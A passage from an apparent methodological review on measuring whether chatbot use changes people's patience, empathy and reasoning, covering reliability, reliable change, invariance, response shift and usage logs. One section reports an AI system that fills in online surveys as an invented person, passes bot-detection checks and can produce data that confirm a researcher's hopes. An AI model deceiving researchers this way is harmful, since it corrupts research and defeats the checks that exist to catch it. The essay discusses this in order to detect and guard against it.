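Two judges who did not know the assignments rated the remaining 151 emails from 1 to 5. Emails from people who had blamed ChatGPT averaged 2.21 for negative emotion, compared with 1.38 from people who had praised it. If the groups were of similar size, that is a *d* of about 0.7. The blamers' emails were also rated more hostile (2.08 against 1.21) and more disappointed (2.78 against 1.61). Bernays and colleagues reported no significant difference between either group and the neutral one, so blaming may have made people harsher, praising may have made them gentler, or both.

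Like the experiments by Tey and colleagues and by Harrell and Traeger, this one measured a state. Participants had just been scolding or praising on instruction, so they may still have been irritated or playing the part, or may just have had the phrases in mind. Any of these effects could wear off by the evening. Jamie was also fictional, so participants would not have to deal with him afterwards. To find a change in a trait, researchers would need emails written before the exposure and weeks after it, about several different mistakes, with no chatbot session just before the writing.

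### Reasoning habits

The four instruments below cover different parts of careful reasoning. Three are questionnaires and the fourth is a short test.

| Instrument | What it asks | What else could raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Need for Cognition | Whether people enjoy hard thinking, such as preferring complex problems to simple ones | Wanting to seem clever |
| Actively open-minded thinking scales | Whether people believe in good standards of thinking, such as looking for evidence against their own views | Knowing the standards without following them |
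| Intellectual humility scales | Whether people accept that their own opinions may be wrong | Low confidence, or a modest manner |
| Cognitive Reflection Test | Three short problems, each with a tempting wrong answer | Skill at arithmetic, or having seen the problems before |

Researchers score the questionnaires by adding or averaging people's ratings, after reversing the items where agreement indicates less of the trait. They score the Cognitive Reflection Test by counting correct answers, from 0 to 3. In its most famous problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05.

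Someone who answers "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem may not have checked the answer, or may have checked but been unable to do the arithmetic. Only the first shows an unwillingness to check. A separate arithmetic test helps to distinguish the two, as does offering money for a right answer. The problems are also so well known that participants may remember the answers, especially in a panel study that repeats the test every year. Participants who take the test at home can ask a chatbot for the answers, in which case their scores would not measure how chatbots have affected their own thinking.

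Need for Cognition is the most direct of the four measures of willingness, but its items are about enjoyment. Someone might enjoy hard problems as much as ever but work through all of them with an AI's help. For a behavioural measure, researchers could give people an article containing a doubtful claim, provide the claim's source, and record whether they open it. Researchers could vary how much effort it takes to open the source, and run the test with and without AI available.

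Intellectual humility scores need particularly careful interpretation. A user who has come to defer to a chatbot on everything would readily agree that their own opinions may be wrong, so their score could rise while they reasoned less carefully. A study that counted every rise as an improvement would mistake this decline for a gain. Measuring whether users also question the chatbot would help distinguish humility from deference.

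### Tasks that suit groups but not individuals

Tasks are often worse than questionnaires for ranking individuals. In *The reliability paradox*, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) traced this problem to two meanings of "reliable". Experimenters call an effect reliable if it appears in study after study, while researchers who study differences between people call a measure reliable if it ranks people in the same order each time.

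In the Stroop task, for example, people name the colour in which a word is printed, and they take longer when the word "red" appears in green. Nearly everyone shows the effect, and in one large project every laboratory that tried to reproduce it succeeded. But the fact that people are so alike in this respect makes it hard to rank them. In the formula that Hedge and colleagues used,

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variance between people}}{\text{variance between people} + \text{variance between sessions} + \text{error variance}}$$

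Suppose that conflicting words slow people by 80 milliseconds on average, and that this average stays the same between sessions. Suppose also that people's true scores have a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds and that measurement error has a standard deviation of 15 milliseconds. Almost everybody will show a slowdown, but the reliability is 100/(100 + 225), or about 0.31, so people's ranking would change considerably on a second test. If true scores had a standard deviation of 30 milliseconds, the reliability would be 0.80 with the same measurement error.

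Hedge and colleagues gave students seven well-established tasks twice, about three weeks apart. The Stroop slowdown had a reliability of 0.60 in one sample and 0.66 in the other. Reliability was lower, at 0.36 and 0.49, for a task in which people must cancel a response they have already begun, and it was 0 for one measure of attention to large shapes over small ones. A task in which people must hold back a response to certain letters had a reliability of 0.76, among the highest for the tasks. Reliabilities for an impulsivity questionnaire given to the same students ranged from 0.70 to 0.91. Most tasks had only 40 to 57 students per sample, so the individual figures are rough.

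Task scores can be unreliable partly because they are calculated by subtraction. In a task where people judge the direction of an arrow surrounded by other arrows, response times had reliabilities of 0.74 when the arrows agreed and 0.66 when they conflicted. The difference between the two times, which is the score researchers want, had a reliability of 0.40. Subtraction removes much of the variation in people's general speed but leaves most of the measurement error.

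These tasks measure attention and restraint, so their exact figures don't carry over to empathy or persistence, although the same arithmetic applies. To find out whether the heaviest chatbot users changed most, a researcher needs a measure that distinguishes between users.

Comparisons between groups suffer too, which some published papers deny. Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025), in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, show that for groups such as treatment and control

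$$d_{\text{observed}} = d_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

With a reliability of 0.36, a true *d* of 0.30 shrinks to 0.18. By the standard sample-size formula, a trial would then need about 970 participants instead of about 350 for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The equation for this shrinkage assumes that the true effect is a fixed fraction of the real spread between people. If chatbots instead slowed everyone by the same number of milliseconds, a task on which people barely differ could still show it clearly, since such tasks are good at detecting effects that are similar across people.

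Dang and colleagues suggest improving the tasks by making them longer and by using statistical models that remove trial-to-trial variation. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes redesigned versions that make people process the conflicting information. These versions reliably told individuals apart in under 100 trials per task. We don't know whether similar redesigns would work for measuring patience with other people.

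### Why questionnaires and tasks for the same trait disagree

Dang and colleagues report that questionnaires and tasks meant to measure the same trait correlate at only 0 to 0.20 on average, in fields that include self-control, empathy and creativity. The correlations are low partly because the tasks are unreliable. The observed correlation equals the true correlation times the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.80 and a task 0.40, a true correlation of 0.50 will appear as 0.28.

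Even a perfect true correlation would appear as only 0.57 in that case. A correlation near zero therefore needs another explanation, and some reliable tasks still correlate poorly with questionnaires. Dang and colleagues argue that the two methods measure different things. In a task, people face an unusual laboratory situation and are usually told to do their best, so the task measures their maximum performance. Questionnaires record people's own impressions of how they usually behave in everyday life. *Do Rating and Task Measures of Control Abilities Assess the Same Thing?* reaches a similar conclusion about self-control and distinguishes ratings from tasks along six dimensions.

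*Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* notes that even a questionnaire about the past four weeks covers far more time than one laboratory session. Huang and colleagues retested 196 people after three months. Questionnaire scores correlated with the earlier ones at 0.66 on average and task scores at 0.44. The correlation for the general factor behind the questionnaires was 0.85. This factor also predicted impulsive buying and social media use better than the tasks did, but participants had reported those behaviours themselves, which gave the questionnaires an advantage.

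A task that ranks people poorly can still track changes within one person. Dang and colleagues cite a study in which momentary changes in people's performance on a restraint task predicted whether they would snack in the next hour, although differences between people on the task did not predict who snacked more. Repeated short tasks may therefore be useful for studying how a chatbot session affects someone's state, while questionnaires and ratings by friends are better suited to measuring lasting traits.

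A trial could find lower self-reported patience but no change on a persistence task, and both results could be correct. People may have become less patient in daily life but still persevere when an experimenter asks them to. Or they may be as patient as before but judge themselves more harshly. Ratings from a partner would help distinguish these explanations, as would evidence that people still understood the questions in the same way.

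### Scales of dependence on AI

Researchers have also begun to write questionnaires specifically about chatbots. Mitchell and colleagues list scales for compulsive or excessive use, unhealthy emotional attachment and behavioural dependency. Statements on such scales typically describe trouble cutting down, distress when the service is unavailable, or turning to the chatbot before anyone else.

These scales measure a person's relation to a chatbot. Patience, empathy and careful reasoning concern how people behave towards everything else, and can change independently of that relation. For example, a blind man who relies on a chatbot to describe his surroundings might score high on dependence because he would be very distressed to lose it, even if his character hasn't changed. A student who uses a chatbot twice a week and could happily give it up might still have stopped checking what she reads.

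Dependence scales are also hard to use in the comparisons that a causal claim requires. People who have never used a chatbot can't sensibly say how they feel when it is down, so an unexposed group has no meaningful score. Some items ask about excessive use, so part of any correlation between dependence and hours of use comes from the scale itself. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research on how people may overestimate a model's usefulness and may misjudge their own dependence on it.

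The scales are more useful for describing how people use chatbots or for testing a proposed mechanism. To test whether attachment to a chatbot displaces human company and so weakens empathy, a study could measure attachment first and empathy some months later. It would still need a separate empathy measure that doesn't mention AI.

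## When a changed score means a changed person

A woman scores 3.6 on a five-point patience questionnaire and 3.3 two years later. To conclude that she has become less patient, a researcher has to assume four things:

1. The fall of 0.3 is larger than errors of measurement and passing moods would produce.
2. It does not come from an unusual first score or from having taken the test before.
3. She understood the questions and used the scale in the same way both times.
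4. She answered the questions herself.

If any of these is false, her score can fall while her patience stays the same. If all of them are true, she has changed, but something other than chatbots may have caused it.

### How far one person's score must move

At a reliability of 0.80, measurement error accounts for 20% of the variation in scores. Clinical psychologists use a questionnaire's reliability to judge whether a patient's score has moved by more than error would explain. Their usual tool is the reliable change index of Jacobson and Truax, which *suddengains*, an article on software for analysing therapy data, sets out as

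$$\text{RCI} = \frac{X_2 - X_1}{S_{\text{diff}}}, \qquad S_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{2 S_E^2}, \qquad S_E = s\sqrt{1 - r}$$

where *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the two scores, *s* is the standard deviation of scores in a comparison population and *r* is the reliability. A value beyond 1.96 in either direction counts as reliable change, because error alone would produce one in only 5% of people who had not changed.

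With a reliability of 0.80, *S*<sub>E</sub> is 0.447 standard deviations and *S*<sub>diff</sub> is 0.632, so a score must move by 1.96 × 0.632, or about 1.24 standard deviations, to count as a reliable change. If patience scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, that is 0.74 points. The woman's score fell by 0.3 points, less than half that.

The index misses most moderate changes. If someone's patience fell by half a standard deviation, their score would have only about a 12% chance of falling far enough to cross the threshold. Among 1,000 people who had not changed at all, about 50 would cross it by chance, half of them upwards. A search for individual users changed by chatbots will therefore seem to find some even if there are none.

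Changes are much easier to detect in groups than in individuals because individual errors tend to cancel out. Suppose everyone's patience fell by a tenth of the individual threshold, or 0.124 standard deviations. Researchers who tested about 200 people twice would have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. With a control group, they would need about 400 people in each group, and more if some people changed more than others. Such a trial could show that chatbots make people less patient on average without showing that any particular person had become less patient.

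An individual's result also depends on which reliability goes into the formula. *Including Empirical Prior Information in the Reliable Change Index* lists several options, including the correlation between two tests and coefficient α, which measures how consistently people answer the different questions in one sitting. A bad mood lowers all the answers in a sitting, so α counts its effect as a real difference. If the trait accounts for 50% of the variation and the situation for another 30%, α would be about 0.80, but scores from two separate months would correlate at only 0.50. Using 0.50 raises the threshold to 1.96 standard deviations. The correlation between months is the better choice for research on lasting change.

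Researchers can lower the threshold by testing people more often. Averaging four tests taken on separate days before the exposure, and another four after it, would halve the threshold to 0.98 standard deviations. *The Duration-Adjusted Reliable Change Index* develops a version of the index that accounts for how long a change lasts.

### Unusual first scores and practice

People with extreme scores tend to score closer to the average next time, because part of what made the first score extreme was error or a bad day. This is called regression to the mean. If two tests correlate at 0.80, people who first scored two standard deviations below average will score about 1.6 below on the second test. If a study recruited people who scored that low on patience and gave them a chatbot, their scores would rise by about 0.4 standard deviations even if the chatbot did nothing. The same happens when people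 take up a chatbot during an unusually bad month, since most of them would have felt better later anyway.

A randomly assigned control group solves this problem because its members regress just as much. Matching heavy users with light users who have the same score can make it worse. Suppose heavy users average 3.2 for patience, light users average 3.6, and nobody's patience is changing. A researcher picks people from both groups who scored 3.4. On a second test, again with a correlation of 0.80, the selected people move towards their own group's average, so the heavy users average 3.36 and the light users 3.44. With a standard deviation of 0.6 points, that gap is a *d* of 0.13, and it looks like harm from chatbots.

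Practice can also change scores. People who have solved one set of anagrams know what to try on the next, so they may persist longer because the task has become easier. Children's scores can also change because they get older between tests. In *Effectiveness of a manual dexterity training program to improve executive functioning*, 25 preschool children received no training and took the tests twice. On six of the tests, between 4% and 24% of the children showed "reliable" improvement, whereas error alone would produce about 2.5%.

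Researchers can reduce practice effects by using different but equally hard versions of a task, and they can subtract the remaining effect by giving the same tests to a control group. The subtraction works only if both groups learn equally from the first test. For example, if the test uses anagrams and people with a chatbot look them up afterwards while the others don't, part of the difference between the groups will come from practice.

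### Whether the questions still measure the same thing

A questionnaire has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way at each time and in each group. Psychologists usually describe a person's answer to question *i* as

$$Y_i = \tau_i + \lambda_i \eta + \varepsilon_i$$

Here η is the person's patience, λ is how strongly the answer depends on patience, τ is the expected answer when η is zero, and ε is error. Invariance comes in levels, each stricter than the one before.

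| Level | What stays the same over time | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong together | Little beyond the general structure |
| Metric | Also λ, the strength of each question's link to patience | How patience relates to other things |
| Scalar | Also τ, so equally patient people give the same answers on average | Average levels of patience |

Suppose one of five questions asks how calmly people handle a long wait for a reply. Before using chatbots, a participant took "a long wait" to mean two days. Now she takes it to mean two minutes, and she rates herself half a point lower. Her average over the five questions falls by 0.1, although she is as patient as before. τ has changed for that question, so scalar invariance fails.

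To test for this, researchers first fit the model to data from all occasions, letting λ and τ differ over time. They then force λ to be equal across occasions, then τ as well, and check at each step how much worse the model fits. *Who plays a more crucial role in adolescent well‐being* uses the common rule that the comparative fit index (CFI), which is 1 for a perfect fit, should not fall by more than 0.010.

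Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) ran this test on chatbot users in *Talk2AI*. Their 770 Italian participants had four weekly conversations with a language model and answered six Need for Cognition questions before each one. When the researchers forced τ to be equal, the CFI fell by 0.011. They counted this as a pass, though it is just over the usual limit. The first and last sessions were only three weeks apart, so the result only weakly supports comparing scores over years. A questionnaire in *User perceptions of individually-tailored health information in digital apps* clearly failed at the same step, with a fall of 0.05.

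Many researchers skip the invariance test. *Fitting RI-CLPM Is Not Enough* (Dang and Ma, 2026) reviewed 186 longitudinal studies in psychology. Of the 597 repeated measures that called for the test, the studies reported one for 35.8% and established scalar invariance for 16.4%. Dang and Ma don't regard the other results as meaningless. Methodologists disagree about whether meaningful comparisons always require invariance, and a scale may still give nearly the right answer if one question has drifted slightly. But researchers who haven't shown invariance need some other reason to think the scores are comparable.

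A scale that passes the test can still give misleading results. If a participant starts judging herself half a point more harshly on all five questions, the model fits just as well as if she had become less patient. The test can detect a question that has drifted away from the others, so it misses a shift that all five share.

### When the user's standards change

The psychologist George Howard and colleagues encountered this problem in 1979 with a programme designed to make people less dogmatic (recounted in Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021, *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*). Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after the programme than before, yet in interviews they described it as beneficial. Howard's team suspected that participants had changed their idea of what counts as dogmatic, and called this a response shift.

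Most later research concerns illness. Vanier and colleagues give the example of a man who rates his back pain at 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain he can imagine. After having a kidney stone, he rates the same back pain at 3. People may also change how much weight they give to different parts of the concept a question asks about, or redefine the concept itself.

Chatbots could cause a response shift by giving people a new standard of patience. Suppose a man rates his friends' patience with him at 4 out of 5. For two years he talks to a chatbot that answers his questions however often he repeats them, and then he rates the same friends at 3. They treat him as they did before, but he now compares them with the chatbot. *Response shifting*, a review of 14 interview-based studies of health, found that patients' standards changed in a similar way, when they compared themselves with people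 in poorer health or with their own past.

The lower rating is misleading evidence about the friends, but it may be good evidence about the man. If he now expects people to be as patient as a chatbot, he may take offence when a friend sighs, and that would be a real change in how he treats others. If he also rates his own patience lower because he can't match the chatbot, but still behaves as he always did, only his standard has changed. Researchers need to observe his behaviour to tell these cases apart. The same ambiguity affects Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that users of an agreeable chatbot became less satisfied with their social lives, since either their social lives or their expectations may have changed.

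Response shifts can be large enough to matter. Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023), in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, reviewed 150 studies that tested for them. Of 4,868 possible shifts, 16.3% were present, and changes of standard typically had a *d* between 0.20 and 0.30. These figures may not carry over to chatbot users, since illness is a more drastic experience than using a chatbot. But even a shift half that size could hide or imitate a modest effect on patience.

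Howard's remedy was the "then-test". At the end of the study, participants rate themselves twice on the same questions, first as they are at that point, then as they were at the start. Both ratings should reflect the same standard. If the woman whose score fell from 3.6 to 3.3 also rates her earlier self at 3.3, the then-test implies that her standard rose and her patience stayed the same.

Then-tests ask people to rate their past selves, but few people can remember how patient they were two years ago. They tend to start from how they see themselves now and adjust for how they think they have changed. A woman who has read that chatbots make people impatient may therefore rate her past self as more patient than she was. Sébille, Lix and colleagues (2021), in *Critical examination of current response shift methods*, add that participants may want to please the researcher or justify the effort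 they have put in. Then-tests are a poor choice for long studies of chatbot use because the public argument about chatbots gives nearly everyone a theory of how they have changed.

Researchers can use anchoring vignettes to check whether participants' standards have changed, without relying on memory. Participants rate fictional people on the same scale they use for themselves. One vignette might read, "Maria's father asks her the same question three times in an evening. The third time, she answers but sighs." If participants rate Maria as less patient two years later, their standard for patience has probably risen, because the vignette hasn't changed.

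*Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality* shows how to correct a score with three vignettes. The researcher replaces each self-rating with its position among the same person's ratings of the vignettes, from 1 (below all three) to 7 (above all three), with even numbers for ties. Someone who rates herself at 3 and the people in the vignettes at 2, 4 and 5 falls between the lowest and the middle one, so her corrected score is 3. If she later rates herself at 2 and the others at 1, 3 and 4, her corrected score is still 3.

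The correction assumes that people judge the characters by the standard they apply to themselves, and that everyone understands the descriptions in the same way. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior* tested both assumptions on older adults' ratings of mobility and cognition in eight countries, and neither held between countries. Vignette ratings can also be very noisy. In *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes* (2020), Topp, Heesen and colleagues had 93 patients rate 16 vignettes twice, three to six months apart. Although most of the average ratings barely changed, the agreement between a patient's two ratings of the same vignette ranged from 0.11 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect. They concluded that the method may not be suitable for studying response shift.

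Ratings that noisy cannot correct one person's score, but a large trial could still use them to compare groups. If the chatbot group came to rate Maria more harshly than the control group did, its members' standards would probably have changed. Researchers can also ask questions that depend less on standards, such as "How many times last week did you raise your voice at someone?" instead of "How patient are you?", though people may miscount.

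### Answers written by AI

All of these methods assume that the participant gave the answers. Westwood built an AI system that fills in online surveys as an invented person (*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, 2025). It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of the questions researchers use to catch inattentive participants and simple bots.

The system also completed personality questionnaires coherently. Its answers to the Need for Cognition questions had an α of 0.99, so a researcher who relied on internal consistency would have judged the data excellent. The invented people also scored unusually high on agreeableness and conscientiousness, averaging 6.12 and 6.21 out of 7. In one replicated experiment, the system guessed the purpose of the study in 85 to 96% of trials, and Westwood warns that such systems can produce data that confirm what the researcher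 hopes to find.

This shows what is possible, but how often it happens is disputed. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that the experiment did not test whether an AI could join a managed panel, keep up an identity and avoid detection over many surveys. They also distinguish such agents from people who get a chatbot's help with some answers. One of these researchers works for Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, and another used to advise it. Prolific also funded a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 recruitment companies as probably not written by a human, and about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Westwood objected that outsiders cannot check Prolific's detection tool.

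People who get help from a chatbot seem to be more common. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short survey in the summer of 2025 and recorded participants' copying, pasting and typing. They suspected AI help in 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. None of the Prolific participants admitted to using AI. These figures may already be too low, because agents that can operate a web browser were not yet widely available at the time of the survey.

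Machine-generated answers add error to any survey. In most surveys that error is unrelated to the question under study, but here the heaviest chatbot users may also be the most likely to have a chatbot fill in the questionnaire. Suppose heavy and light users both have a true average patience of 3.5, and a chatbot filling in the questionnaire would score 4.5. If 20% of heavy users and 2% of light users let it answer, the averages become 3.70 and 3.52. With a standard deviation of 0.6 points, heavy users appear more patient by a *d* of 0.3. If chatbots had made heavy users less patient by that amount, the study would show no difference.

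Random assignment doesn't remove this problem, because a trial that gives one group a chatbot and asks the other to avoid AI also makes it easier for the first group to answer the questionnaires with AI. Written tests of empathy are especially vulnerable because chatbots write kindly. Janet Xu of the Stanford Graduate School of Business first heard of the problem from a colleague who had noticed survey replies that were longer than usual, had fewer typos and were suspiciously nice.

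Deleting answers that look AI-generated can bias the comparison much as dropout does, because those who now hand every form to a chatbot may be the kind of people whose habits have changed. Detection is also unreliable. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that existing detectors caught simple uses of AI, but their accuracy fell towards chance when an AI imitated a whole respondent. Looking for behavioural traces across all of a respondent's answers worked better. Records of pasted text are little help with most trait questionnaires, because people only tick boxes.

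### Supervised tests and other people's reports

The most direct safeguard is to have people answer with a researcher present and without their phones. Xu and Malkin found that their online participants commonly browsed other websites during the survey, but saw no browsing in an earlier pilot with 88 students who took part in person. But supervision is expensive, and people who can come to a laboratory may differ from those who can't. The researcher's presence may also make participants try harder or describe themselves more favourably.

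A cheaper design would supervise a random sample from each group and let everyone else answer at home. If heavy users score 3.7 at home and 3.5 under supervision, while light users score 3.5 in both places, AI-written answers are a likely reason for the heavy users' higher score at home. Supervision would also help ensure that the same person takes the survey each time. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Facebook posts in which people buy and sell Mechanical Turk accounts, so a score could change between two surveys because the account has a new owner.

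Reports from partners and friends can help show whether a man who rates himself as less patient has changed or only judges himself more harshly. His wife's reports help less if she also talks to a chatbot every day, since her standard may have risen with his, and she could also have an AI fill in the form. Two people may also use the same scale differently. *Parent-Adolescent Discrepancies in Perceiving Parental Psychological Control and Autonomy Support* found that scalar invariance did not fully hold between parents' and teenagers' answers. A wife who gives her husband a 3 when he gives himself a 4 may therefore agree with him about how he behaves. Comparing how far each of their ratings moves over the two years is more informative.

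## Recording chatbot use and behaviour in daily life

To link a change in someone's patience to chatbot use, researchers need a record of that person's exposure, meaning how much they used chatbots, what kind of use it was, and how the chatbots behaved. They also need to know how the person behaves on ordinary days, away from laboratories and yearly questionnaires.

### How well people report their own use

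Most studies ask people how much they use a chatbot. Research on older technologies suggests that the answers are inaccurate. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021) pooled 106 comparisons of self-reported and logged digital media use and found a correlation of only about 0.38 (*A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies between logged and self-reported digital media use*).

Errors of this size can hide an effect. Suppose logged chatbot use correlates at −0.20 with change in patience. If people's misreports are unrelated to their patience, reported use will correlate with the change at only 0.38 × −0.20, or about −0.08, and a study will need roughly seven times as many participants to detect it. Misreports can also produce a false correlation, because people who fear that chatbots are ruining their patience may both overestimate their use and rate themselves as less patient.

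People can err in either direction when they report their own use. In *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025), the logged times of about 60% of TikTok users fell within the range they reported, give or take 25%, and nearly all the others reported too much. *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (2025) found that teachers in Sierra Leone also reported more use of a teaching chatbot than its logs showed. But 40% of them said they had lent their phones to colleagues who wanted to use the chatbot. The logs would record a colleague's questions under the owner's name, so some of the mismatch may come from errors in the logs.

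People may also underreport their AI use. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, asked workers on the recruitment platform Prolific whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study, and 11% said yes. The researchers also examined the ChatGPT histories of 408 other workers who used it at least weekly, and 68% had used it for this purpose. About 63% of the surveyed workers were also weekly users. If they behaved like the 408, at least 43% of the whole sample should have said yes. Embarrassment does not seem to explain the gap, because an indirect method that concealed individual answers gave an estimate of only 14%. People may forget a question they asked a chatbot two years ago, or not think of it as help.

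The same histories can show whether participants use chatbots to answer researchers' questionnaires. AI help appeared in only 1% of 712,930 submissions, but the odds of such help roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in daily ChatGPT use. The heaviest users' answers are therefore the most likely to be contaminated.

People also misjudge what they use chatbots for. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked 52 people to rank eight ways of using AI in personal matters, such as having it make a decision or lay out options. The researchers then had a language model sort 140,834 messages from the same people's ChatGPT or Claude histories. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent use. Having the AI decide came fourth in people's reports but first in their records. Some of this discrepancy may come from sorting errors, since the model agreed well but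 far from perfectly with human experts, or from participants understanding the categories differently.

### What each kind of record leaves out

| Record | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Use of every service, and people's reasons for it | Whatever people forget, miscount or conceal |
| Browser extension or purpose-built app | Exact times and text during the study | Earlier use, and use on other devices |
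| Donated history | Years of past conversations | Other services, deleted chats, and people who refuse to donate |
| Company data | Very many users of one service | Most of what happens in users' lives |

Even a complete log of one service often misses part of a person's exposure. Of the donors whom Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues studied, 76.5% used another AI service more than once a month. *Safety Nudges* (2026) dealt with this by asking participants to keep to either ChatGPT or Claude for two weeks while an extension for desktop Chrome recorded their conversations. This restriction makes the log more complete but may change the habits researchers want to observe. The extension also cannot record conversations on a phone.

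People who know that someone will read their conversations may write differently. Donated chat histories avoid this problem because donors wrote most of them before anyone asked for them, but donors may not be representative of all users. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), the 237 users of the companion service Character.AI who shared their chat logs were more likely to be single, had used the service for longer and disclosed more about themselves than participants who did not share theirs. The study corrected for this with a Heckman model, which estimates each person's probability of donating and adjusts the results accordingly. This correction depends on the researchers having correctly modelled what makes people donate. If people whose tempers have worsened are ashamed of their chats and keep them private, and no variable in the model reflects this, the results will still be biased.

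Privacy measures can also limit the uses of donated data. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) collected the full chat histories of 36 undergraduates and deliberately kept no link between each history and the student who donated it. This protects the students, but researchers cannot later match a student's answers on a patience questionnaire to that student's history.

Companies hold the largest records. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI ran automated classifiers over more than three million conversations so that no employee had to read them. The researchers could link the results to individual accounts and to 4,076 survey responses. But the company did not routinely collect basic facts like gender or earlier experience with AI, and it could not tell whether a user had just lost a job or a parent.

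### Why minutes are not a dose

Minutes of chatbot use are not interchangeable, because they differ in purpose, in how the chatbot replies and in what it remembers about the user.

Even among heavy users, the amount of emotional content varies widely. Phang and colleagues studied about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most almost never had conversations that triggered the classifiers for emotional content, but a few triggered them in more than half of their conversations. In *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, OpenAI and MIT Media Lab note that averages over a whole platform may hide any effects on such a small group.

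How people relate to an AI companion may matter more for their loneliness than how many hours they use it. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) sorted 467 users into five profiles by how they related to their AI companion. Average loneliness ranged from 2.63 to 4.05 across the profiles, while weekly use had no significant association with loneliness (*p* = 0.063). This is only weak evidence against an effect of hours, because the *p*-value was just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The profiles accounted for only 4% of the variation in loneliness, and lonely people may have formed different relationships to begin with.

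Chatbots' behaviour also changes over time. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) analysed InVivoGPT, a collection of about 138,000 ChatGPT conversations donated by 300 people, who obtained them through their right under European law to a copy of their data. Between mid-2024 and October 2025, the share of ChatGPT's messages with human-like language, such as "I am glad", rose from about 30% to about 60%, while the share of users' messages with such language stayed between 20% and 30%. Recording only how long people use ChatGPT would miss this change.

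Memory has a similar effect within one person's use. A chatbot that has stored a year of a user's complaints about a sister can answer the next complaint in a way that it could not for a new account. Two people who type the same words to the same model on the same day may therefore receive different exposures.

A chatbot's behaviour also affects what people use it for. Cheng, Lam and colleagues found that models built to take a particular side led people to ask them more questions that left a judgement to the model. A researcher who compares only people with the same purposes will miss any effect that works by changing those purposes.

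A useful record would include each conversation's time, length, purpose, model version and memory setting, along with a score for how the chatbot replied. Researchers could then choose the measure that suits the mechanism they are studying. For the worry about empathy, they might count the conversations about a quarrel in which the chatbot took the user's side. They can also vary the chatbot's behaviour in experiments.

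### How use changes over months and years

InVivoGPT covers December 2022 to January 2026, and its donors had been active for about two years on average. Their use seemed to broaden. The average Shannon index of topic diversity per person rose from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 in mid-2025. With natural logarithms, that is equivalent to going from roughly three equally common topics to between five and six. The share of donors who treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a month rose from around 40% to nearly 70%, though such exchanges still made up only 9.1% of the average person's use. The share of conversations in which people followed a suggestion from the model rose from about 11% to almost 50%.

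This does not necessarily mean that people were gradually drawn in. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. Use of the service as a whole changed quickly, with simple look-ups falling from 62.4% of tasks to 49.2% and writing tasks nearly doubling to 11.6%. Individuals hardly changed. Their messages, for example, became 6 to 10% more complex. Changes across the whole service were about three times as large as those within individuals, mainly because newcomers used it differently from earlier users. People who later became heavy users already behaved distinctively at the start.

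Both results may be right. The Copilot study lasted six months and measured coarse features such as task type and message length, whereas InVivoGPT covers three years in which ChatGPT gained new abilities, including a more natural voice. But the InVivoGPT trends are limited as evidence about individuals. Monthly averages include whoever was active that month, so the arrival of new users could produce a trend. Researchers could check for this by grouping donors by when they started and following each group separately. People who have more conversations also tend to cover more topics and are more likely to have at least one companionable exchange. And donors needed at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, which excludes people who tried ChatGPT and gave it up.

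Hicke and Tomlinson acknowledge that their averages may hide individual changes in opposite directions. Phang and colleagues looked for such changes by fitting a straight line to each heavy user's emotional use over three months. Most lines were nearly flat, but emotional use rose or fell in small groups of users. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or events in people's lives had caused the changes. Some of the falls may be regression to the mean, since people entered the heavy-user group on a day when their use was exceptionally heavy.

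Cheng, Lam and colleagues found that, over nearly four years, users asked the AI for a verdict or a decision in a growing share of their personal questions. They could not fully separate changes in users from changes in the models. Even if they had, the rise would show only a change in how people use chatbots.

### A fortnight of prompts

Experience sampling, the method used in the studies that Fleeson described, lets researchers collect data on people's daily lives. Participants answer short questions on their phones about what has just happened, instead of summarising months of experience.

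Suppose a team wants to know whether chatbot users are patient with other people. It divides the hours from 8 a.m. to 10 p.m. into seven blocks of two hours and sends one prompt at a random moment in each. Over two weeks that makes 98 prompts. Each prompt expires after fifteen minutes, so that nobody can answer the whole day's questions from an armchair in the evening. A prompt might ask:

1. In the past hour, did anyone keep you waiting, interrupt you or need something explained again?
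2. How calmly did you respond, from 1 to 7?
3. Have you used a chatbot since the last prompt, and what for?
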